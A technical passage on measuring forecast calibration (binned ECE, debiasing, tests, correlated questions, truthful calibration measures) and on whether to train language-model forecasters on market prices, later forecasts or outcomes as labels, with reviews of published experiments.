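Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern with more realistic data. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generated artificial results from those curves, so they knew the true error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. They also simulated how many samples a test needs if it may raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10%.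 (They used a root-mean-square version of the error, which gives more weight to large gaps, so the numbers carry over to ECE only roughly.)

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts show some measured calibration error by chance. On average, this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. With ten bins of forecasts near 0.5, it takes 4,000 questions to reduce it to 0.02 and 16,000 to reduce it to 0.01.

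### Choosing the bins

Using fewer bins also lowers the floor, since each bin holds more questions. With 1,000 forecasts near 0.5, the floor is 0.028 for five bins and 0.056 for twenty. But wide bins hide real errors. If half the forecasts are 0.02, half are 0.08, and 5% of the events in each half happen, every forecast is off by three percentage points. A bin from 0 to 0.1 would still have a mean forecast and an observed frequency of 0.05, so the binned ECE would be zero.

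Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. For any choice of bins, and any model whose outputs vary continuously from 0 to 1, they construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In this case, the model's outputs are far too high on half of each bin and far too low on the other half. The effect is smaller in real models. For an image classifier evaluated on 25,000 images, fifteen bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice that.

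A binned ECE has an upward bias from chance and a downward bias from cancellation within bins, and which is larger depends on the data. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size.

The type of bin also matters. In the example with 0.02 and 0.08, two equal-mass bins (each with the same number of forecasts) would separate the two values and recover the error of 0.03. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins consistently less biased than equal-width bins, partly because the classifiers' confidence scores were so skewed that most fell in the top equal-width bin. But equal-mass bins become wide where forecasts are sparse. If few forecasts lie above 0.95, the top bin might start at 0.8, and its average would be weak evidence about labels of 0.97.

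*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst distort the results, deliberately or not. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) derives a limit on the number of bins for a related problem, forecasts of a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. The largest number of bins that still gives a test the desired power grows with n²ε⁴, where n is the sample size and ε is the error to detect. Halving ε therefore cuts this limit by a factor of sixteen. The formula uses a different definition of ECE and doesn't apply directly to yes/no questions.

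### Correcting for chance

If chance inflates each gap by a predictable amount, one can subtract it. This works well for squared gaps. The corrected estimate that Kumar and colleagues study, which comes from meteorology, is

Σ w_b [(o_b − f_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1)]

where w_b is the share of forecasts in bin b. For a calibrated bin of 100 forecasts at 0.5, the squared gap averages 0.0025, and so does the correction. For the 100 forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the uncorrected value was the 0.0055 that appeared as "reliability" in Murphy's decomposition. The correction brings it to −0.0003. No forecaster has a negative squared error, but as an estimate the number is reasonable: it means that the data show no miscalibration beyond what chance would produce.

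The correction also reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value. Kumar and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, and to the square root of the number of bins with it. Going from ten bins to forty therefore takes twice as many samples with the correction, instead of four times as many.

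Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard decomposition overestimates the reliability term and underestimates uncertainty, and that no decomposition can remove the bias entirely. The resolution term can be too high or too low. Small differences in any of the terms are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a source of labels.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator of the absolute calibration error exists, even for a forecaster who always says 0.5. If the events happen at a rate θ, the true error is |θ − 0.5|. With n outcomes, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. That polynomial can't equal |θ − 0.5| for every θ, because polynomials are smooth and |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5.

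*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes one approximate correction, proposed by Kumar and colleagues. It replaces each observed frequency with random draws around it, measures how much this raises the ECE, and subtracts the increase. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this removes less than half of the bias. In the example with ten bins of 100, the gaps already contain one round of noise, and a second round raises the average gap from 0.040 to 0.056. Subtracting the difference of 0.016 leaves about 0.023 (calculated before rounding), although the true calibration error is zero.

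Roelofs and colleagues propose adding equal-mass bins for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that events with higher forecasts happen more often. Their method had the least bias in simulations of realistic classifiers, while a debiased estimate did better when the model was perfectly calibrated. Choosing between them therefore depends on what one already believes about the forecaster's calibration, which is what the estimate is meant to measure.

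Berta and colleagues instead accept an estimate that tends to be too low. They split the questions into five parts, use four of them to learn whether forecasts around each value run too high or too low, and apply the result to the fifth. If forecasts near 0.7 seemed too high, each such forecast in the fifth part contributes 0.7 − Y to the estimate, where Y is the outcome. On average, these contributions equal the true gap if the learned direction is right and minus the gap if it is wrong, so the expected total can't exceed the true error.

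They compared 17 estimators on 176 yes/no classifiers, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true errors, which had a median of 0.012. For the absolute error, most estimators that fitted and measured on the same data were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. The typical held-out estimate was 84% of the true error. Ordinary ECE with fifteen equal-mass bins was still statistically tied with their default method in accuracy. The held-out method is most useful to someone who wants to avoid reporting miscalibration that isn't there. For someone about to use a source's forecasts as labels, the greater concern is missing real miscalibration, so an estimate that tends to be low is less cautious.

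### Measures without bins

Without bins, ECE groups only identical forecasts, so tiny changes in the forecasts can change it a lot. If a forecaster says 0.5 a thousand times and half the events happen, the ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount, every forecast becomes its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the ECE jumps to about 0.5.

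Distance from calibration avoids this by measuring how far, on average, the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. For the shifted forecasts, this distance is almost zero. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that the distance is at most the usual measure, binned ECE, plus the average bin width. With ten equal-width bins, a binned ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.12.

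Smoothing is the other common approach. Smooth ECE takes the difference between each outcome and its forecast, smooths these differences along the forecast scale with a bell curve, and adds up the absolute values of the result. It automatically sets the width of the curve equal to the resulting smooth ECE. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but smooth ECE is a different quantity, so its values aren't directly comparable with published ECEs.

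These measures can also be small when forecasts have errors that matter for labels. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.49 and none of those events happen, while the other half are 0.51 and all of those events happen. Moving every forecast to 0.50 gives perfect calibration, so the distance is 0.01. But the ECE is 0.49, and anyone who uses the forecasts as event probabilities is off by 0.49 every time.

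### Testing for calibration

A test checks only whether a perfectly calibrated forecaster could plausibly have produced the record. The simplest version replaces each outcome with a random draw that is 1 with the stated probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. The average simulated ECE is the noise floor for that set of forecasts, and the share of simulated values above the real one shows how surprising the real one would be if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Without this step, treating any positive ECE as a failure rejects well-calibrated models too often.

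More elaborate tests can detect smaller calibration errors. *T-Cal* (2022) bases a test on a debiased estimate of squared calibration error and proves that, if the number of bins grows with the sample size at the right rate, no other test can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. That rate depends on how smoothly the true frequency varies with the forecast, which the user has to assume. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives an algorithm, fast enough for large samples, that tests whether forecasts are perfectly calibrated or at least a chosen distance from perfect calibration.

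Passing a calibration test with 300 questions means little, because the test would miss most errors of a few percentage points. A test with a million questions would detect even a trivial error. A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail result, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives one for the squared version of the ECE. A common shortcut is to resample the questions with replacement and recompute the ECE each time, but, as with the correction above, this adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already in the data. With ten bins of 100 questions, the resampled values for a calibrated forecaster average 0.056, so an interval built directly from them is too high.

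### Correlated questions

All of these calculations treat questions as independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. Five questions about the same election night may all turn on the same polling error. If a bin's n questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the bin carries as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 100 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is 33 questions, and the noise floor near 0.5 rises from 0.04 to 0.07. If each group always resolves the same way, only 20 questions' worth of information is left and the floor is 0.09.

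Asking about one event on several dates has the same effect. Ye and colleagues' 3,965 event-date pairs come from 1,028 events, so an ECE computed from all the pairs would be much noisier than one computed from 3,965 independent events.

Resampling whole events or groups of questions, instead of single questions, accounts for correlated outcomes when estimating the spread of the measured calibration error, if one knows which questions belong together. A shock that moves many markets at once, such as a war or a financial crisis, also correlates outcomes across groups, and this resampling doesn't account for that.

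### When honest forecasts score worse

Calibration measures have another defect, which more questions reduce but don't remove. A forecaster who knows the event probabilities can sometimes get a lower ECE by stating different ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) illustrates this with events in groups of three: a coin flip, then an event that certainly won't happen, then one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. The coin flips rarely come out exactly half heads, so an honest forecaster's ECE is usually positive.

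A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin. They then say 0.5 for the event that can't happen if the coin lands heads, or for the event that must happen if it lands tails. In each group, exactly one of the two events forecast at 0.5 occurs, and the ECE is zero. The strategy does worsen the Brier score, which doubles from 0.083 to 0.167. Haghtalab and colleagues found a flaw like the ECE's in every existing measure they examined that gives accurate forecasts a vanishing penalty, including smooth calibration error and distance from calibration.

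That trick requires seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show that a forecaster who must submit all forecasts at once can use an easier trick, which is to give the same number every time, as the base-rate forecaster does. Replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. With 1,265 questions and a base rate of one half, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.011 if all the forecasts share a bin, compared with 0.028 for a perfect forecaster whose forecasts fill ten bins.

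Researchers have since fixed much of this. Haghtalab and colleagues compute smooth calibration error on a random subset of the questions, so a forecaster can't know which past deviations need offsetting. Honest forecasting then comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. Hartline and colleagues give a measure that is exactly truthful when all forecasts are submitted at once. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random threshold, sums forecast minus outcome in each bin, adds the squares of the two sums, and averages over thresholds. For honest forecasts of independent events, the expected total is the same wherever the split falls, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving forecasts between bins. They also show that squared ECE with equal-mass bins is truthful if ties are broken at random, which makes it an easy replacement when comparing models on a fixed test set. The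 proof assumes independence, so correlated questions weaken this guarantee as well.

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be exactly truthful when forecasts are made one after another. After an unlucky run of coin flips, a forecaster can always improve their score by misreporting later probabilities to offset the earlier errors. But such runs are rare, and Gokul, Hu and colleagues show that adding a small amount of squared error to a calibration measure brings the possible gain close to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

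### What to report alongside a low ECE

A reader needs to know the number of resolved questions and the number of separate events behind them. They also need the number and type of bins to reproduce the ECE, and the noise floor for those forecasts and bins to interpret it. An ECE of 0.03 is unremarkable for a calibrated source if the floor is 0.028, but a sign of real error if the floor is 0.005. The uncertainty interval for the ECE should come from a method that accounts for both the upward bias and the grouping of questions by event.

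The error in each range of forecasts matters most to a developer who plans to use extreme prices as labels, but those ranges often contain few resolved questions. If 5% of 1,265 forecasts are at 0.97, that is 63 questions, and about two of those events should fail to happen if the source is calibrated. But if such events happened only 93% of the time, there would still be about a one in six chance of two or fewer failures. The report should give the number of questions in each range so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

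It also helps to report calibration error by topic, since opposite errors can cancel when topics are pooled. But splitting the data makes each estimate noisier. With five topics of 253 questions each, sorted into ten bins per topic, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would show an average error of about 0.06 in each topic. For a single topic, it is often better to use two or three bins, or to compare only the average forecast with the share of events that happened.

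## What happens when a biased forecast is used as a training label

A model trained on market prices learns their systematic errors. These errors can be hard to detect, since prices that run two percentage points too high can easily pass a calibration check on a thousand questions. The main reason to train on prices anyway is that an open question has no outcome yet. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the prices of Polymarket's 512 highest-volume markets as labels for unresolved events, on the view that no better approximation to the true probability exists.

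### The best report against a biased label

Suppose the policy earns a reward of −(f − m)² for a forecast f when the training label is m, and suppose it has all the information F available on the question date. Its expected loss is

E[(f − m)² | F] = (f − E[m | F])² + Var(m | F)

The forecast affects only the first term, so the best report is E[m | F]. The same algebra shows that the Brier score is proper, except that here the label's average replaces the event probability. If labels for questions like this one average p + b, the policy learns to forecast p + b.

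Take a labeler that shrinks every probability toward one half:

m = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5)

Suppose a labeler assigns 0.86 to events whose probability is 0.95. A policy trained on these labels will learn to forecast 0.86 for such events, and more training questions won't correct the error. Against outcomes, its expected Brier score on these events is 0.0556, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95. Against the labels, however, a forecast of 0.86 gets a perfect score of 0, while 0.95 scores 0.0081. A developer who trains and tests on the same labeler's forecasts therefore won't see the bias in the test scores.

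*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that squared error against a substitute for the outcome is strictly proper if and only if the substitute's average, given the event probability, equals that probability. Individual labels can still be far from the event probability.

The condition concerns the mean because forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. If the policy were trained with absolute error, the best forecast would be the median instead. In the spacecraft example, a correct February price is 0.80 more often than not, so absolute error would teach the policy to forecast 0.80 in December instead of 0.60.

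A developer who knows the distortion can undo it. Suppose a language model labels questions yes or no and is wrong 10% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. For events with probability p, its labels average 0.1 + 0.8p, the same shrinkage as before. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes "surrogate scoring rules", which estimate such error rates and adjust the score so that on average it equals the score against the true outcome. With squared error, this means replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1.125 and −0.125. The correction depends on knowing the error rates, and it adds noise. At p = 0.6, the corrected label has a variance of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a true outcome.

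### Noise, and what the policy can see

Training compares forecasts sampled for the same question. The difference in reward between two forecasts f₁ and f₂ is

(f₁ − f₂)(2m − f₁ − f₂)

When two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, are compared by their squared error against the same label, the one closer to the label's mean scores better on average. The difference between their squared errors has a variance of 4(f₁ − f₂)² times the variance of the label, so independent, zero-mean noise in the label makes each comparison less reliable without changing which forecast scores better on average. Bias in the label can change which one does. For example, if the true probability is 0.60 and the labels average 0.65, a forecast of 0.68 scores better on average than a forecast of 0.60, and more data with the same bias makes that result more certain.

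Noise still matters in practice, because a model needs many more questions to learn the same thing from noisy labels. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2021) shows that, for a broad family of scores, replacing the outcome with a substitute that has the same conditional mean leaves the expected score difference between two forecasts unchanged. If the substitute also varies less than the outcome, the comparison becomes more precise. A later forecast that is correct given everything known at its date always meets both conditions. In the spacecraft example, the February price has a variance of 0.06 around its mean, a quarter of the outcome's 0.24.

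In an example from finance, Holzmann and Klar simulated 1,000 daily forecasts of how much an asset's price would fluctuate, and compared the correct type of model with three simpler ones. When they scored the forecasts against squared daily returns, the test statistics were between 0.8 and 1.0, far from significant. The sum of squared five-minute returns estimates the same quantity with less noise, and when they scored the forecasts against that sum, the statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4.0.

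Averaging a labeler's repeated answers removes only their randomness. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) studies training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In linear regression, averaging k responses from the teacher makes the noise in the labels shrink in proportion to 1/k, but the average still converges on the teacher's mean response, including any bias.

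Whether an error acts as noise or as bias depends partly on whether the policy can distinguish the questions that have it from those that don't. Suppose a market's prices are 0.05 too high on half of all questions and 0.05 too low on the other half. If the policy can't distinguish the halves, it learns the average, and the errors cancel. If one half is sports and the other is politics, any language model can distinguish them and will learn both errors. A more capable policy should therefore learn more of a labeler's systematic mistakes.

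Experiments on people have given mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews one in which scoring people against a substitute for the true outcome improved their forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another, people predicted the box office revenues of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median answer. They beat random guessing, but were much more accurate on other questions where their answers were compared with the true revenues. It isn't clear how well they understood the median rule, so the gap may not come from the labels.

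### Trading variance for bias

A slightly biased label can still be the better choice when data are scarce. Suppose N similar, independent events all have probability p, and someone estimates p by averaging the labels. The expected squared errors are

outcomes: p(1 − p)/N

biased labels: b² + v/N

where b is the bias of the labels and v is their variance. Outcomes become more accurate once N exceeds

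(p(1 − p) − v) / b²

For p = 0.6, b = 0.05 and v = 0.0025, this is 0.2375/0.0025 = 95 events. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Similar events | Outcomes | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 95 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The break-even point falls quickly as the bias grows, from about 594 events at a bias of 0.02 to 24 at a bias of 0.10. It also depends on p. The shrinking labeler has no bias at p = 0.5, so near that value its labels are better than outcomes for almost any N. At p = 0.95 its bias is −0.09 and outcomes vary less, so with the same v, outcomes are better from the sixth event on.

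N, the number of training questions "similar" to a given one, can't be counted, because a language model generalizes across questions that differ in many ways. The formula also treats label errors as independent. If a rumor pushes up a hundred prices on the same day, averaging over those hundred labels won't remove the error it adds.

Research on training classifiers with a teacher's probabilities has found the same tradeoff. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) describes such labels as reducing variance but introducing bias wherever the teacher is imperfect. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) adds that a more accurate teacher can provide worse labels, because a teacher can pick the right class more often without estimating its probability well.

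Witkowski and colleagues used 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, to test two ways of picking the better of two forecasters. The first scored both forecasters against outcomes. The second scored them against the average forecast of all participants after doubling its log-odds, which moves 0.70 to about 0.84. They then checked which choice agreed with the results on 30 other questions. The adjusted average picked the better forecaster slightly more often with up to four questions, and outcomes did so with five or more. They estimate that with 30 questions, outcomes identify the better forecaster 82% of the time and the adjusted average 73%. They suspect that the average was slightly biased. Ranking two people is a different task from learning a probability, so the crossover at five questions doesn't apply to training.

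### The simulation by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues simulate this trade-off for three labels: the market price on the question date, a later price and the outcome. They use the network from the spacecraft example, in which π is the chance of a good interim report, β is the chance of success after a good report, and α is the chance of success after a bad one.

The simulated market uses estimates of these three numbers, each with two kinds of error added on a logarithmic scale. "Biased noise" stands for mistakes that expert forecasters make collectively even under ideal conditions. "Unbiased noise" stands for chance differences in which forecasters took part. The early price combines all three estimates. For the later price, the simulation draws whether the report was good, then uses the market's estimate of β or α accordingly. The outcome depends on the true value of β or α. Lee and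 colleagues repeat this N times, average each kind of label, and measure the squared distance from the true December probability.

In these results, the early price has the lowest variance and the highest bias, the outcome has the highest variance and the lowest bias, and the later price is in between on both. The early price is therefore best for small N and the outcome for large N. Increasing the market's bias lowers the N at which outcomes become best. The later price can be best at moderate N, particularly when the market's estimate of π is badly wrong.

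In the spacecraft example (π = 0.6, β = 0.8, α = 0.3), the later price doesn't use the market's estimate of π because the report has already arrived. Suppose the market takes π to be 0.8 and β to be 0.85. The December price is then 0.74, a bias of 0.14. February prices average 0.63, a bias of only 0.03, with a variance of about 0.073. The December price is the best label for up to three events, the February price for four to about 186, and the outcome for more than that.

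This ordering isn't a general law, though. It depends on which of the three numbers the market gets wrong.

| Market's mistake | Bias of December price | Average bias of February price |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0.8 instead of 0.6 | +0.10 | 0 |
| β = 0.9 instead of 0.8 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| π = 0.5 and β = 0.9 | 0 | +0.06 |

Waiting until February corrects the first mistake completely but leaves the second unchanged. In the third row, two mistakes cancel in December, and waiting removes only one of them. A later price can therefore be a more biased label for December than the December price, even though it is closer in time to the outcome.

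Lee and colleagues chose the noise levels in their three scenarios for illustration and did not estimate them from any market. The simulation shows that each label can be the best one, but not which is best for real questions. The noise is also slightly biased, because errors that average zero in the logarithm of a probability raise its average, by about 2% if their standard deviation is 0.2. And the simulation averages labels for identical events, whereas a policy has to learn from questions that are only similar.

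### When the model labels its own questions

Using a later forecast to correct an earlier one is an old idea in machine learning. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises the forecasts made on days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a similar method in 1959.

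Sutton uses a board game to explain the advantage of training on the next forecast instead of the outcome. A player reaches a new position, which leads to a position known to lose 90% of the time, but the player wins anyway. Training on the outcome would label the new position a win, while training on the next forecast would give it a 10% chance of winning. The 10% label is more sensible because the win came from luck later in the game.

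Sutton also tested the idea on a random walk. Each walk starts in the middle of five positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. The task is to estimate the chance, from each position, that the walk leaves on the right. Across 100 training sets of ten walks each, learning only from final outcomes gave the worst estimates. When the methods trained repeatedly on the same ten walks, learning only from the next forecast gave the best estimates. With a single pass, the best method also used some information from later in the walk.

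Two conditions support this success, and self-labeled forecasting questions may lack both. First, the current position in the random walk contains everything relevant to what happens next. Sutton notes that the method can fail otherwise. For example, if the bad position always leads to a win when the player arrives from the new one, the 10% label is badly wrong. Second, every walk ends in a real outcome, and Sutton's proof that the forecasts converge to the right values relies on this. If a question never resolves, nothing in its own data corrects a bad later forecast.

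Even if a language model's February forecast is biased, it can be a useful training label for the model's forecast from the previous December because it draws on more news. But Xu et al. report that language-model forecasters are often poorly calibrated. Because the same model produces the labels and then learns from them, its miscalibration can feed back into the next round of labels.

This bias could compound over repeated rounds of training. As a rough illustration, suppose that each round's label multiplies the log-odds of the model's current forecast by 1.2, and that training reproduces the label exactly. A correct initial forecast of 0.70 then becomes 0.73, 0.77, 0.81, 0.85 and 0.89 over five rounds, as its log-odds grow by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Repeated shrinkage causes a similar error in the opposite direction. Five rounds with the shrinking labeler would lower a forecast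 of 0.95 to about 0.65.

The calculation assumes that the same distortion applies each time, that no outcomes enter the training, and that no news arrives between the forecast and its label. News would weaken the feedback, because a forecast made after decisive news depends less on what the model would have forecast before it. Keeping the labeler fixed stops the compounding. If the original, untrained model supplies every label, the 0.70 becomes 0.73 and stays there.

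Mixing in outcomes also limits the bias. If half the labels are outcomes and half come from the shrinking labeler applied to the current model, the model's forecast for an event with a probability of 0.95 settles at 0.875 over repeated rounds. If only a fifth of the labels are outcomes, it settles at 0.75.

### Mixing prices and outcomes

The same approach works with market prices. A label that gives weight w to the outcome and 1 − w to the price has a bias of (1 − w)b, so an equal mix has half the price's bias. In the earlier example, at the break-even point of 95 events, an equal mix also has half the expected squared error of either label alone, if the errors in the price are unrelated to the outcomes. The best weight on the outcome is about 0.10 with 10 similar events and about 0.91 with 1,000, so no single weight suits every kind of question.

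*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mix of forecast and outcome to train a model to predict whether announced company mergers will go through. The forecast is a probability inferred from the target company's share price seven days after the forecast date, when the price has had time to reflect the news. Its weight in the label is 0.3 when the companies announce the merger and falls smoothly to zero as the deal approaches resolution. The actual outcome gets the remaining weight. For example, if the share price implies a 0.2 probability of a bad outcome for shareholders shortly after the announcement, the label for that outcome is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.76 if it happens and 0.06 if it doesn't. If the market's estimate is correct, these labels average 0.2, so they are unbiased.

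Without the market component, the model's Brier score on 404 later deals worsened from 0.151 to 0.181. This version of the score gives good and bad outcomes equal total weight. Jajal and colleagues tested the model only with and without the mix, so the result doesn't show whether 0.3 is a good weight.

An earlier method used the crowd's forecast to limit how far the outcome could move the label. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They kept a forecast only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's and was within 0.15 of the crowd's forecast. They then averaged it with the crowd's forecast to make the training target. If the crowd's forecast was 0.60 and the event happened, they kept forecasts between 0.60 and 0.75, and the targets were between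 0.60 and 0.675. The filter left 13,253 examples, and they trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

They added the limit and the averaging because selecting forecasts that beat the crowd tends to reward overconfidence, but the two steps only reduce that bias. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 0.80 is correct, and the selected targets are 0.85 after a yes and 0.75 after a no, with the same number of targets per question either way. The targets then average 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.83, which is too high. A weighted average of price and outcome avoids this bias because it moves the label four times as far after a no as after a yes, so the movements cancel on average.

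Halawi and colleagues built a system from this model and a newer, untuned version of GPT-4. The system was well calibrated, and most of its remaining error on their validation questions was underconfidence. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to hedge. If so, two opposite biases may have partly offset each other.

Lee and colleagues list two further ways to combine the sources. One keeps the outcome as the label but penalizes forecasts for differing from the market price, less so when the market has few participants. If the penalty is a squared distance, this is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the outcome and the price, so part of the price's bias remains. The other gives the policy the price as an input and trains it on outcomes alone. The label stays unbiased, and the policy can learn how much weight to give different kinds of prices. But this requires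 resolved questions for training and a market price for every question on which the policy applies what it learned.

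## Experiments comparing outcomes, market prices and past frequencies as labels

Nobody can count how many similar questions a model learns from, so choosing between outcomes and prices as labels requires experiments. A clean experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions with different labels, then score every copy against the outcomes of new questions. Much of the published work also changes something besides the labels, or scores the model against the same kind of label it trained on.

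### Coin flips in place of answers

Amit Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, includes an arithmetic experiment in which the exact value behind each label is known. Levy took word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math questions, kept those with answers between 25 and 75, and treated the answers as percentages. One version of the training rewarded a model for getting close to the answer, measured by squared error. Another used the same reward but replaced each answer with a random label, so that a problem with the answer 40 got the label 100 with probability 0.4 and the label 0 otherwise. A control version rewarded the model only for using the required format.

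After 512 examples, the model trained on direct answers got about 75% of problems right, compared with 65% for the model trained on coin flips and 67.5% for the control, which was trained on the format reward alone. The coin-flip runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so direct answers led coin flips by four standard deviations. Levy concludes that the noise is usually "actively harmful", meaning worse than the control. But the coin-flip model trailed the control by only one standard deviation, and in one of two early runs it scored closer to the direct-answer model than to the control.

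Coin flips slow the learning because they often reward the worse answer. If the right answer is 40, a sampled answer of 50 beats 40 whenever the coin gives 100, which is 40% of the time.

The experiment is close to a worst case for outcomes as labels, though. A yes/no label has a variance of at least 0.1875 when the event's probability is between 25% and 75%, but only 0.0475 when it is 95%. The direct labels are also exactly right, which isn't guaranteed for market prices. And the accuracy measure is harsh for a test of forecasting, because it counts an answer of 41 instead of 40 as wrong, while a forecast of 0.41 instead of 0.40 adds just 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Levy's broader conclusion that true probabilities allow "orders of magnitude faster training" can't be tested without measuring how many coin flips a model needs to match one trained on true probabilities, and accuracy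 after 512 examples doesn't show that.

### Small models trained on Polymarket prices

Encouraged by the arithmetic result, Levy trained small versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on the prices of 512 high-volume Polymarket markets. Each model got the question, the resolution rules and a news summary written by another language model. The score was negative cross-entropy, which is the expected logarithmic score if the event happens with a probability equal to the market price m:

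m ln f + (1 − m) ln(1 − f)

Higher is better. Levy ran each size twice and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model from 2024, as the reference.

| Model | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 ± 0.023 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 ± 0.035 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 ± 0.148 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not trained) | −0.62 ± 0.10 | |

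All three sizes finished ahead of Claude on average, and size made no clear difference. The thesis treats this as evidence that prices work well as labels in practice.

These scores measure agreement with prices, including any mistakes in them, so the table can't show whether the trained models forecast events better than Claude did.

Even as measures of agreement with market prices, the scores should be compared with a baseline. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 whatever the price. All three Qwen models scored below this before training, and Claude scored only slightly above it. About three quarters of the 1.5B model's improvement brought it up to −0.69, which it could have reached just by no longer giving confident wrong answers. The best constant forecast is the average price, which the thesis doesn't report. If the average were 0.15, a constant forecast of 0.15 would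 score −0.42, the same as the trained 1.5B and 7B models.

The spread for the 7B model is also wide. If ±0.275 is the standard deviation of its two runs, they ended near −0.21 and −0.60, and the worse run was about level with Claude. (The text of the thesis gives a narrower range for the plateau, from −0.48 to −0.3.)

Levy argues that the models stopped improving because the summaries held too little information. In one example, a summary written in October 2025 wrongly gave yes as the resolution of a market on whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by July 11. The model answered 100%, while the market traded at 0.006. With longer summaries, the small trained models improved somewhat and Claude improved much more. In the ceasefire example, the label was practically an outcome already, because the deadline had passed three months before the summary was written.

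In a note added in October 2026, Levy checked for another weakness. Eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, and four of these were in the set behind the table. Levy calculated that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, assuming an average over all 512 questions. The validation set held only 128 questions, and if all four were in it, the limit would be 0.156, below the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between Claude and the trained models.

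### The collapse to 50%

Levy also tried using outcomes as labels, with resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and could look up Wikipedia articles as they stood before the question date. They consistently ended up forecasting 50% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy thinks outcomes were probably too noisy for training at this scale.

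That explanation seems incomplete. Unbiased noise doesn't favor 50% over other numbers, and a model that can't tell one question from another can still learn how often events happen. If 40% of the questions resolved yes, forecasting 40% every time would score 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A short training run might well not achieve that improvement, even though the outcomes contain the information needed for it.

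In the October 2026 note, Levy adds that the experiment used standard-deviation normalization, and that this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results, including the coin-flip arithmetic. But this normalization tends to make forecasts overconfident, so it doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50% either. The Wikipedia experiment also differed from the Polymarket one in its questions, information and use of tools, any of which could have caused the failure.

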